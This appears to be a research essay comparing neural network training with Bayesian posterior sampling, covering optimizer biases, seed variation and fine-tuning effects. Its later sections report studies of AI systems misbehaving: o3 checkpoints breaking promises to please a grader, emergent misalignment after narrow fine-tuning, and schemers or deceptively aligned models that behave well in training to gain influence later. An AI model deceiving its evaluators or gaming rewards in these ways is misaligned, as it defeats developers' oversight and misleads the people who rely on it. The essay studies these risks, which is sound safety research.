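The order of the training data has no effect on the posterior, so changing it tests whether training samples from the posterior. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) compares two runs on modular arithmetic that differ only in this order. The network began to generalize in the first epoch with a regular order, but with a random order it memorized the training set and showed no generalization within 5,000 epochs. Training therefore doesn't necessarily sample from the posterior once it fits the data. The result is still compatible with the two-state model, where the order of the data could simply change the rate of switching. Other changes that only shorten the delay before generalization, such as the preconditioned updates in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), are also compatible with this model.

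An experiment can separate the views only if it shows where training ends up. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, using a model small enough to sample. The model compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, with only one input active at a time. Each input is represented by an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The five-corner solution has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069, while the six-corner solution has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. Lower λ matters more when the training set is small, and lower loss matters more as it grows, so the favoured solution switches from five corners to six. The theory predicts this switch at about 600 examples, and in Monte Carlo sampling it occurred between 600 and 700.

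SGD on 1,000 examples also moved between polygons, with sudden drops in the loss, but Chen and colleagues never saw it go from five corners to six. They conclude that a change in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training, though they conjecture that the changes seen in training do have counterparts in the posterior. The step from five corners to six could be very rare. They also started SGD from unusual points, either near a four-cornered solution or at posterior samples for 100 examples. Even so, the posterior at 1,000 examples favours a solution that SGD did not reach in several thousand passes through the data, and there was no late transition to it of the kind seen in grokking.

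Together with the reversal that Varma and colleagues found, this suggests that volume can predict which solution the network ends up with when training can move it from one solution to another. Delayed generalization is consistent with both views. If runs that share a posterior still differed after longer training, that would be evidence against the volume account.

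## Experiments that change only the optimizer

Changing the optimizer doesn't change the posterior if the architecture, training data and prior over weights stay the same. So if two optimizers differ in how often they return particular functions, at least one of them isn't sampling the posterior.

Let D be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two optimizers give to any set of functions. By the triangle inequality, at least one optimizer is D/2 or more away from the posterior on the same measure. This argument doesn't require an estimate of the posterior, so it works for networks that are too large to sample. It doesn't show which optimizer is further away, though, and agreement between optimizers is only weak evidence that they match the posterior, because both could differ from it in the same way.

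### Three optimizers and one example

Suppose a linear classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its weights start at (0, 0), and its only training example is (2, 1), with a positive label. Gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1). Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so it moves them along (1, 1). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, so it moves them along (1, 0). All three fit the example after one step, but they label some other points differently.

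A sampler that draws directions uniformly at random keeps those within 90 degrees of (2, 1). The table's last column gives the share of the kept directions that produce the same two labels as each optimizer.

| Method | Label of (1, −1.5) | Label of (−0.5, 2) | Share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Positive | Positive | 11% |
| Sign descent | Negative | Positive | 46% |
| Coordinate descent | Positive | Negative | 43% |

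The sampler labels the first point positive about 54% of the time, gradient descent always does, and sign descent never does. Gradient descent also gives the rarest pair of labels, even though its direction, (2, 1), is at the exact centre of the directions that fit.

### Margins in different norms

Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent are all forms of steepest descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size. They differ in the norm that measures this size. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm, sign descent the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute entry) and coordinate descent the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute entries).

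Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove a general rule for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier separates the classes, the loss is exponential and the steps are small enough, steepest descent in any norm satisfies

minₙ yₙ⟨w(t), xₙ⟩ / ‖w(t)‖ → max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of minₙ yₙ⟨w, xₙ⟩

The right-hand side is the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can achieve. In the example, the best weights with no entry above 1 are (1, 1), with a margin of 3. The best weights whose absolute values sum to 1 are (1, 0), with a margin of 2.

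The rule holds for every starting point, whereas in the two-weight model with squared error, random starts led to exact posterior samples. But the starting point can still affect the direction of the weights for a very long time. Suppose the starting weights in the example have length 1 and are perpendicular to (2, 1). Gradient flow on the exponential loss fits the example almost at once, but takes about a billion units of time to turn the weights to within six degrees of (2, 1).

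No such rule holds for squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues give a regression problem with two examples where steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm ends at different solutions for different step sizes. Even with infinitely small steps, steepest descent doesn't reach the solution with the smallest norm. They also show that AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, can give results that depend on the starting point and step size even with the exponential loss.

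*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the margin results to homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a power of their weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends them to momentum, Adam and Muon, provided that the network is smooth and the learning rate decays. These theorems guarantee only that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin, and a network can have many such points. They also describe the end of very long training, and some biases of training don't correspond to any norm. The theorems give good reason to expect different optimizers to find different functions, but they don't predict which functions ordinary training will find.

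### Adam and simple features

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. On the first step m/√v is 1 or −1, so Adam starts as sign descent, and a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as a weight with a gradient of 1. Adam usually also adds a small constant to the denominator. Earlier proofs that included this constant showed that Adam maximizes the ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does, because the gradients eventually become much smaller than the constant. Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin instead when the constant is left out. *Flavors of Margin* describes the version without the constant as arguably closer to real training runs.

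*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of optimizer can change what a ReLU network learns. In its synthetic data, the negative class is one cluster on the left, and the positive class is two clusters at the upper and lower right. The horizontal position x₁ almost separates the classes, but the best boundary bends and also depends on the vertical position x₂. Under gradient flow, every neuron ends up pointing left or right, so the network predicts sign(x₁). Under sign descent, the smaller vertical gradients cause steps as large as the horizontal ones, so some neurons end up pointing diagonally and the network predicts sign(3x₁ + |x₂|). The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and an ordinary classification loss, Adam's boundary also bent, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 points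 higher than that of gradient descent at a similar training loss.

The differences were often much larger when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. In one task, the network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, and each training image had a patch whose colour revealed its class. The test images had the colours swapped, so a network that used only the patch would get nearly everything wrong. In a "Dominoes" task, each image combined a photograph of a vehicle, which determined the label, with a digit that predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time. A Boolean task combined a staircase function of eight variables with a single variable that matched the function's value 90% of the time. The table also includes two standard datasets, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CivilComments (online comments). For these and Dominoes, it gives accuracy on the worst-classified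 group of test examples.

| Task | SGD | Adam | When training stopped or accuracy was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch | 66.6% | 86.0% | Training loss of 0.005 |
| Boolean, large starting weights | 89.6% | 97.9% | Lowest comparable training loss |
| Boolean, smaller uniform starting weights | 95.6% | 97.3% | Lowest comparable training loss |
| Dominoes, 95% agreement | 0.8% | 14.2% | 500 epochs or convergence |
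| Dominoes, 99% agreement | 0.0% | 0.2% | 500 epochs or convergence |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% | Best worst-group validation accuracy |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% | Best worst-group validation accuracy |

The patch and Boolean results are the best evidence that the two optimizers find different functions, because both reached a similar training loss. For the Boolean task, Vasudeva and colleagues also searched over learning rates for each optimizer. Yet changing the scale of the starting weights reduced the gap from 8.3 points to 1.7, mostly by improving SGD, so that scale can matter as much as the optimizer.

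The CivilComments result is harder to interpret because SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower than Adam's, so SGD may just have learned the task less well. Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam there but only one for SGD. On CelebA, where the average accuracies were close, the difference in worst-group accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

### Muon and rare classes

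Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It accumulates past gradients in a matrix B, factors this as B = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and moves the weights along −UVᵀ, which replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. If a gradient has components of strength 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves a hundred times as far along the stronger one, while Muon moves equally far along both. Without momentum, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof that Muon with exact factorization maximizes the spectral margin of linear classifiers. But it also finds that Muon can lose this bias and take on that of the Frobenius norm, which is the ℓ2 norm of all the entries.

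*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of equal steps when some classes are rare. In its linear model with squared error, each class has its own component. Gradient descent learns common classes faster, while the spectral method without momentum learns all components at the same speed until each is complete. With three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, the paper's formulas imply that gradient descent has learned 70% of the rarest class's component when it has learned 90% of the most common one's. When the spectral method reaches the same 90%, it has already finished the rarest class's component. But both methods end at the same solution, so in this model the optimizer affects the final function only if training stops early.

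Their experiments mostly fit this. On digits whose colour matched their class 99% of the time, Muon did better than two similar optimizers on the exceptions, especially early in training. On the Dominoes task, Muon led Adam early, but Adam eventually caught up. Even after extensive tuning of every optimizer, Muon had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Adam was slightly better than Muon on MultiNLI and about equal on CelebA with enough training. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between Muon and SGD than for a lasting difference between Muon and Adam.

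In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Muon had a clearer advantage over Adam on rare facts. They trained a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others in the training data. SGD, Adam and Muon all learned the facts about frequently mentioned people almost perfectly, but Muon did much better on the rarely mentioned ones. Applying Muon only to the matrices thought to store facts (the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention) gave most of the benefit.

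They also prove a version of this for one optimizer step on a single layer that stores K facts. Suppose a fifth of the facts make up four fifths of the data. When gradient descent has learned at least one fact almost perfectly, it gives the right answer for the worst-learned fact a probability of order K^(−15/16), hardly better than guessing. Muon learns the worst-learned fact almost as well as the best-learned one. Adam can produce either result, depending on how the facts are encoded.

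Muon lowers the loss faster than Adam, which complicates this comparison. On ordinary web text, a model of the same size had a validation loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps. In the one-layer experiments, the imbalance between facts first grew and then shrank as the loss fell, for every optimizer, so an optimizer can look more balanced just because it is further along. At equal loss, Muon was still more balanced than gradient descent in the one-layer models, but Wang and colleagues don't report an equal-loss comparison for the language model's rare facts.

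Equal steps also have drawbacks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show for deep linear networks and linear attention that a simplified Muon is fast because it avoids saddle points. It therefore loses gradient descent's tendency to learn simple solutions before complex ones. In their experiments, Muon had trouble finding structure shared by several tasks, and they warn that it may be prone to fitting misleading features. This need not contradict the results on coloured digits, where the misleading feature, colour, was the strongest component of the data and the useful one was weak. Treating components equally should help in that case and hurt when the weak components are mostly noise.

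### Forgetting and sparse weights

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that an architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and that the optimizer further limits which of them training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network with SGD, AdamW or Shampoo on three MNIST tasks in sequence, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. They tuned each optimizer separately and, in each of ten trials, started all three from identical weights. Shampoo takes account of interactions between weights, and without its running averages it takes the same steps as Muon without momentum. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their hidden activations had a lower effective rank.

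Tuning each optimizer separately and starting them identically makes this a fairly clean comparison of optimizers. It is a less direct test of Bayesian sampling, because the network no longer had the earlier data when it learned the later tasks. A Bayesian learner would carry its posterior from one task to the next and would not forget in this way.

Pascanu and colleagues' other example is an existing method for making networks sparse, meaning that most of their weights are near zero. The method replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is above 1, and trains φ instead. With α = 2 and very small steps, a given gradient moves θ at a speed proportional to |θ|. A weight of 0.01 therefore moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small. They point out that training θ directly, with the factor |θ| built into the optimizer, would give the same dynamics.

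The two versions give a Bayesian sampler different priors. If φ has a standard normal prior, θ is within 0.01 of zero about 8% of the time, compared with 0.8% if θ itself has that prior. So the first version puts some of the preference for sparse weights into the prior, while the second puts all of it into the optimizer. Whether a bias counts as a departure from the posterior therefore depends partly on which variables the prior describes.

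### Step size and batch size

Changing the settings of a single optimizer can also change the function it finds. Near a minimum with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ is above 2/η, the distance grows and the weights can't settle there. A larger step size lowers this limit, which rules out the sharper minima.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, tested whether step size was restricting networks that forecast how much stock prices will vary. After training a fully connected network with SGD, they continued training it with a learning rate ten times smaller. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling. In a copy that kept the old learning rate, the curvature stayed the same. The network had therefore not settled at a minimum before the change.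 Some other combinations of network and optimizer responded weakly or not at all.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) found that large steps can make the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss surface. The loss then levels off, but the noise in SGD keeps moving the weights towards sparse solutions. The longer the steps stayed large, the sparser the learned features became, without any explicit penalty. This sparsity resembles the clusters of identical neurons that Chen, Kunin and colleagues found after long training at a high learning rate.

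Batch size matters for Adam and Muon because gradient noise partly undoes their rescaling. For example, suppose sign descent is training two weights whose average gradients are 0.1 and 0.01, and the noise from one example has a standard deviation of 1. With single examples, the signs are nearly random and the average steps are 0.08 and 0.008, a ratio of ten to one, as in gradient descent. With batches of 10,000 examples, the noise falls to 0.01 and the average steps are 1 and 0.68, so the two weights move at similar speeds. This fits a result from *The Rich and the Simple*, where Adam's boundary was less curved with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

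*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) describes a similar effect for Muon. Small-batch noise restores the tendency to learn strong components first, and smaller batches also gave representations of lower effective rank in vision and language models. At a batch size of one, a linear classifier's gradient has only one nonzero singular value, so setting that value to 1 is the same as dividing the gradient by its length. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves that the spectral method without momentum then becomes normalized SGD, and that momentum can restore its full-batch bias. Muon's bias therefore depends on the batch size and momentum.

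### Similar errors and different forecasts

The forecasting study by Cortesi and colleagues is the most careful comparison of whole functions. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination. The average test errors were close, between 0.575 and 0.591 on a normalized scale. They then measured how much two networks' forecasts differed on about 565,000 test examples.

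To remove the effects of random starts, every optimizer trained each architecture from the same three sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer did. The two networks' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Comparing test errors would therefore miss almost all of this modest change in the function.

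Weight decay is the main reason not to attribute the whole effect to the optimizer. Cortesi and colleagues chose its strength separately for each optimizer, and even equal strengths can have different effects. With SGD, weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior. AdamW subtracts ηλ|w| from the size of a weight at each step, where λ here is the decay strength. If the rest of the update is at most about η, as in sign descent, the weight's size can't stay above 1/λ. This resembles a limit on the largest weight more than a Gaussian penalty, and Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that AdamW minimizes the loss under such a limit in some conditions. A cleaner test would turn weight decay off for every optimizer.

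Two networks can compute different functions even when a path of low loss connects them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) connected language models trained with AdamW to ones trained with Muon by a path through weight space. On the kind of text the models were trained on, the loss rose only slightly along the path. On other text, some models along the path did better than the average of the two original models' results. The choice of optimizer can also affect later training. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning made models worse, and that the damage grew with the strength of the updates.

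Some optimizers reach nearly the same function. In the forecasting study, switching from Adam to Muon changed a transformer's forecasts no more than rerunning the same optimizer did. Adam and SGD also gave similar forecasts for a recurrent network when their random starts were unmatched. Mingard and colleagues found that the optimizer had only a small effect when they counted functions on 100 ordinary MNIST images. Those images resembled the training data, whereas the swapped patches, on which Adam and SGD differed by 19 points, broke a pattern that every training image followed.

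## Observations of language models trained more than once

Language models with nearly equal scores on familiar text can differ greatly on unfamiliar text, even when only the random seed changes. A Bayesian sampler's draws also differ from one another, so variation between training runs is not by itself evidence against a Bayesian account of training. It has to be compared with the variation between the sampler's draws.

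### What independent posterior samples would show

Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well, and rule A has a posterior probability of 0.6. About 60 of 100 independent posterior samples would follow rule A, so training runs that split 60 to 40 would match the posterior, even though the seed determines which rule each network follows. If rule A had a posterior probability of 0.99, the same split would be strong evidence that training departs from the posterior. Too little variation would also be a departure, as in the two-weight model, where every run from zero ends at the same function.

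Comparing two orders of the training data, like comparing two optimizers, can show that training departs from the posterior without an estimate of the posterior. If 70% of runs follow rule A with one order and 30% with another, at least one of those rates is 20 points or more from the posterior probability of rule A. The comparison takes many seeds, because with 50 runs for each order, chance alone gives the gap between the two rates a standard deviation of up to 10 points.

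Part of the variation between runs can also come from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on the same small dataset of sentence pairs. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower task.) The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With an unlimited test set, the estimated standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08. So about 93% of the smaller model's variance came from the particular examples in the test set, while about 86% of the larger model's variance reflected real differences in accuracy between runs.

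None of the following studies estimated a posterior over functions, so they provide evidence about how training behaves but don't measure how much it differs from Bayesian sampling.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test examples was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but don't imply each other.

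All 100 networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random weights of the final classifying layer and the random batches of data. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some used syntax with fair success, while the others mostly ignored word order. Juneja and colleagues later found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

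McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases. A Bayesian sampler with a weak preference between the two rules would also vary, so the result could simply mean that the posterior is broad. Separate basins are consistent with this explanation, because a posterior can have mass in both. But if the share of training runs in each basin doesn't match its posterior mass, a barrier between the basins would make it hard for longer training to correct the mismatch.

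Because the fine-tuned copies start from one pretrained network, they should vary less than independent posterior samples, which would each need their own pretraining run. A fair baseline for this experiment would treat the pretrained weights as given, for example with a Gaussian prior centred on them, and sample only what fine-tuning changes.

### Two rules for forming a question

A similar choice comes up when a network learns grammar from scratch. To turn "the dog can bark" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary verb (a hierarchical rule) to the front. Both rules give "can the dog bark?", but only the hierarchical rule correctly turns "the dog that can bark will sleep" into "will the dog that can bark sleep?". A training set without such sentences is consistent with both rules.

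*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) attributes unstable hierarchical generalization to the training data. That explanation is compatible with Bayesian sampling, because changing the data changes the posterior. The posterior may put nearly all its mass on one rule for some datasets and split it between two rules for others. To test whether gradient descent departs from Bayesian sampling, one would have to hold the dataset fixed and compare the share of seeds that learn each rule with that rule's posterior probability.

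### Abilities that some seeds never learn

Some abilities appear suddenly as language models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that these jumps occur because performance across random seeds has a distribution with several peaks. Its experiments test Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that requires both knowledge and the ability to answer in a set format. The sudden improvement comes mostly from learning the format. Near the size at which the ability emerges, the paper predicts that models trained with some seeds will learn it and others will fail.

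When the distribution of scores across runs has two peaks, the average may not match any run's score. For example, if every run scores either 25% or 65%, and the share scoring 65% rises from 10% to 90% between two model sizes, the average rises from 29% to 61%, although no run scores 29% or 61%.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked at when this happens during training. It used the Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random initializations for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a network learned the attention patterns that the task needed. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text.)

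These networks may not fit their training data equally well, and even a tiny difference matters with so much data. If learning an ability lowers the average loss by 0.0001 nats per token, then over 100 billion training tokens it multiplies the likelihood by e^10,000,000. A Bayesian sampler would then almost always return a network with the ability, unless such networks have a correspondingly smaller prior mass, which is possible. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to a log prior probability of about −830 million nats, so a difference of just over 1% in that figure would cancel the advantage. Two-peaked outcomes could therefore mean that some runs are stuck in regions with little posterior mass, or that the posterior has two peaks.

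### Why fine-tuning can change more than it needs to

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice might start giving harmful answers about other things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues that found the effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. Even a rank-one change to the weights can cause it. The same researchers also argue that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

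A linear model shows how this could happen. Let the network represent a medical prompt as (3, 1) and any other prompt as (3, 0), where the first number is a feature that all prompts share. Fine-tuning has to raise the output on medical prompts by 1. The narrow solution, which affects only medical prompts, changes the weights by (0, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1) and stops after a change of (0.3, 0.1), which also raises the output on other prompts by 0.9. The narrow change is more than three times as long because it relies only on the weaker medical feature.

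A Bayesian sampler also tends to produce the broad change. With a standard normal prior on each weight's change, the change in output on other prompts has a posterior mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Only about 5% of samples change that output by less than 0.1. So a tendency toward broad changes doesn't by itself distinguish gradient descent from sampling. In this model, gradient descent changes the output on other prompts by 0.9 every time, whereas 17% of posterior samples move it in the opposite direction.

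Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule for the same fine-tuning task. They found no strong examples of runs that stayed better aligned on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Both findings suggest that the starting model and the data matter more here than the learning schedule. But a search through learning schedules covers only solutions that gradient descent can reach, so it can't show that narrow solutions are rare in the posterior.

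The misalignment is also less stable in some experiments than in others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but largely because those responses had different lengths. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Response length is part of the training data, so sensitivity to it isn't path dependence. But the cycles show that the latest stage of training can outweigh the earlier ones. A Bayesian learner that kept all the earlier examples in its posterior would be harder to switch back and forth.

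The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured amount of emergent misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for the broad generalization as an open question.

### Deference to the grader during one training run

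In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A model could score well by pursuing what its developers intended or by pursuing whatever it believes the grader rewards. The second strategy is called reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the developers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model can behave exactly as intended if it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

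Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two strategies. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

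They applied this to saved stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. At an early stage, the copies broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap also grew in log-odds, from 0.7 to 4.2, so the increase isn't just an effect of measuring in percentages. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on points of style also rose on average, though the strength of the trend varied.

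This is good evidence that the stage of training can affect how a model generalizes, but weak evidence of path dependence. The late model had received more reward feedback, so a Bayesian learner's posterior would have changed too. The study also covers a single run, so it can't show whether another seed would have produced the same trend. The posteriors calculated in the paper describe uncertainty about how often a model does something, not a distribution over functions.

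vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result as a course project with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result suggests that this convergence isn't universal, but the two models differ in so many ways that it doesn't identify the cause.

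### How a trait spreads

Let p be the share of a model's answers that have some trait, and let Δ be the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

so the log-odds of the trait grow in proportion to Δ. This model multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward and then rescales, which has the same form as Bayesian updating. Two kinds of answer with equal rewards therefore keep their original ratio.

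Ordinary gradient ascent needn't preserve the ratio between the probabilities of equally successful strategies. Suppose the model has an adjustable score for each strategy, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient for strategy i is pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄), where Rᵢ is its reward and R̄ is the average reward, so a common strategy's score changes faster than that of a rare one with the same reward. If two equally successful strategies start at 1% and 2% of answers and the other 97% fail, the first is at only about 4% by the time the second reaches 90%. Bayesian conditioning on success would leave them at 33% and 67%.

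Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the strategies a model starts with influence what it learns. Small random differences early on could then lead to large ones later.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives an extreme example of how much training runs can differ. In what Zhong calls mostly a toy project, a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, was trained 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and chose its own reward for each answer. The request for a reward was worded one way in half of the runs and another way in the rest. The resulting models had very different characters, including one that claimed human-like feelings and one that spoke like a party loyalist. But because each model set its own rewards, the runs had no common target, and therefore no common posterior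 to compare them with.

### Varied environments

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The variety of training environments may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

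The model with separate scores gives one possible reason. Suppose that training uses E environments, each with its own shortcut, and that one general strategy works in all of them. All the strategies earn full reward when they work. Each shortcut's score rises only when training visits its environment, while the general strategy's score can rise every time. If g and h are the exponentials of the general strategy's score and a shortcut's score, the gradient equations keep

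1/g − E/h

constant throughout training. The general strategy eventually takes over if this quantity starts out negative, which means that E must exceed the initial ratio h/g. If the general strategy accounts for 0.01% of answers at the start and the shortcut for 10%, that takes more than 1,000 environments.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar pattern. Reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough. The boundary where it began to dominate was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The condition E = h/g also gives a straight line on such a plot.

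Sampling can also favour general strategies when training is varied, and it may need far less variety than gradient descent to do so. For example, a random network might have the general strategy with prior probability 1/10,000 and the right shortcut for each environment with probability 1/10, independently. With five environments, the prior probability of having all five shortcuts is 1/100,000, so the posterior already favours the general strategy by ten to one. This ratio depends heavily on the independence assumption, because shortcuts that share machinery would be more likely to occur together. Finding that varied training produces more reward-seeking wouldn't show whether training departs from the posterior, because either procedure could produce this effect. An experiment would have to compare how much variety each procedure needs.

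## Arguments about predicting learned objectives

Several objectives can produce the same behaviour in training but lead to different actions later, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Reaching the coin and reaching the location had earned the same reward, so training did not favour one objective over the other.

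*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could all earn full reward in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to it. A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain influence once deployed. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayesian inference, because it starts with an implicit prior over motivations and updates on how well each one does in training. A volume-based forecast has the same form, but the prior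 for each objective is the total prior probability of the functions that pursue it.

### Posterior odds and the reach factor

For a function f that fits the training data, define the reach factor as

R(f) = P_OPT(f|S) / P_B(f|S)

It is above 1 if training produces f more often than sampling does, and below 1 if training produces it less often. Many functions can pursue the same objective, so the reach factor of an objective A divides the share of training runs that end at any of these functions by their total posterior probability. For two objectives A and B,

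P_OPT(A|S) / P_OPT(B|S) = [P_B(A|S) / P_B(B|S)] × [R(A) / R(B)]

This follows from the definition, so it holds however the network is trained. Forecasting from volume alone means assuming that the last ratio is close to 1.

Suppose that volume favours A over B by 1,000 to 1, but A's reach factor is 10,000 times smaller than B's. Training then favours B by 10 to 1. If A and B are the only possibilities, R(A) is 0.091 and R(B) is 910. Training therefore under-produces A by a factor of only 11, and most of the reversal comes from over-producing B, which sampling would almost never return.

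In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger measures such gaps in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger thinks that training favours deceptive models by default. He also thinks that a gap of ten bits might be easy to close, while one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different training process. In the worked case, A gains 10 bits from volume and loses 13.3 to the reach factors, so an intervention worth 3.3 bits in A's favour would make the odds even.

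Functions that gradient descent finds but sampling would miss have very large reach factors. If gradient descent always recovered Alexander and colleagues' 5 by 5 matrix to within 0.1 in every free direction, the reach factor of that neighbourhood would be at least 30 million in the wide limit. Gradient descent may also miss functions that sampling favours, such as large parities. Their reach factors are then close to zero, provided that some runs fit the data in another way.

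Using the NNGP in place of the finite network's posterior gives a different ratio,

P_OPT / P_NNGP = R × (P_B / P_NNGP)

which could be large even if training sampled the finite posterior perfectly.

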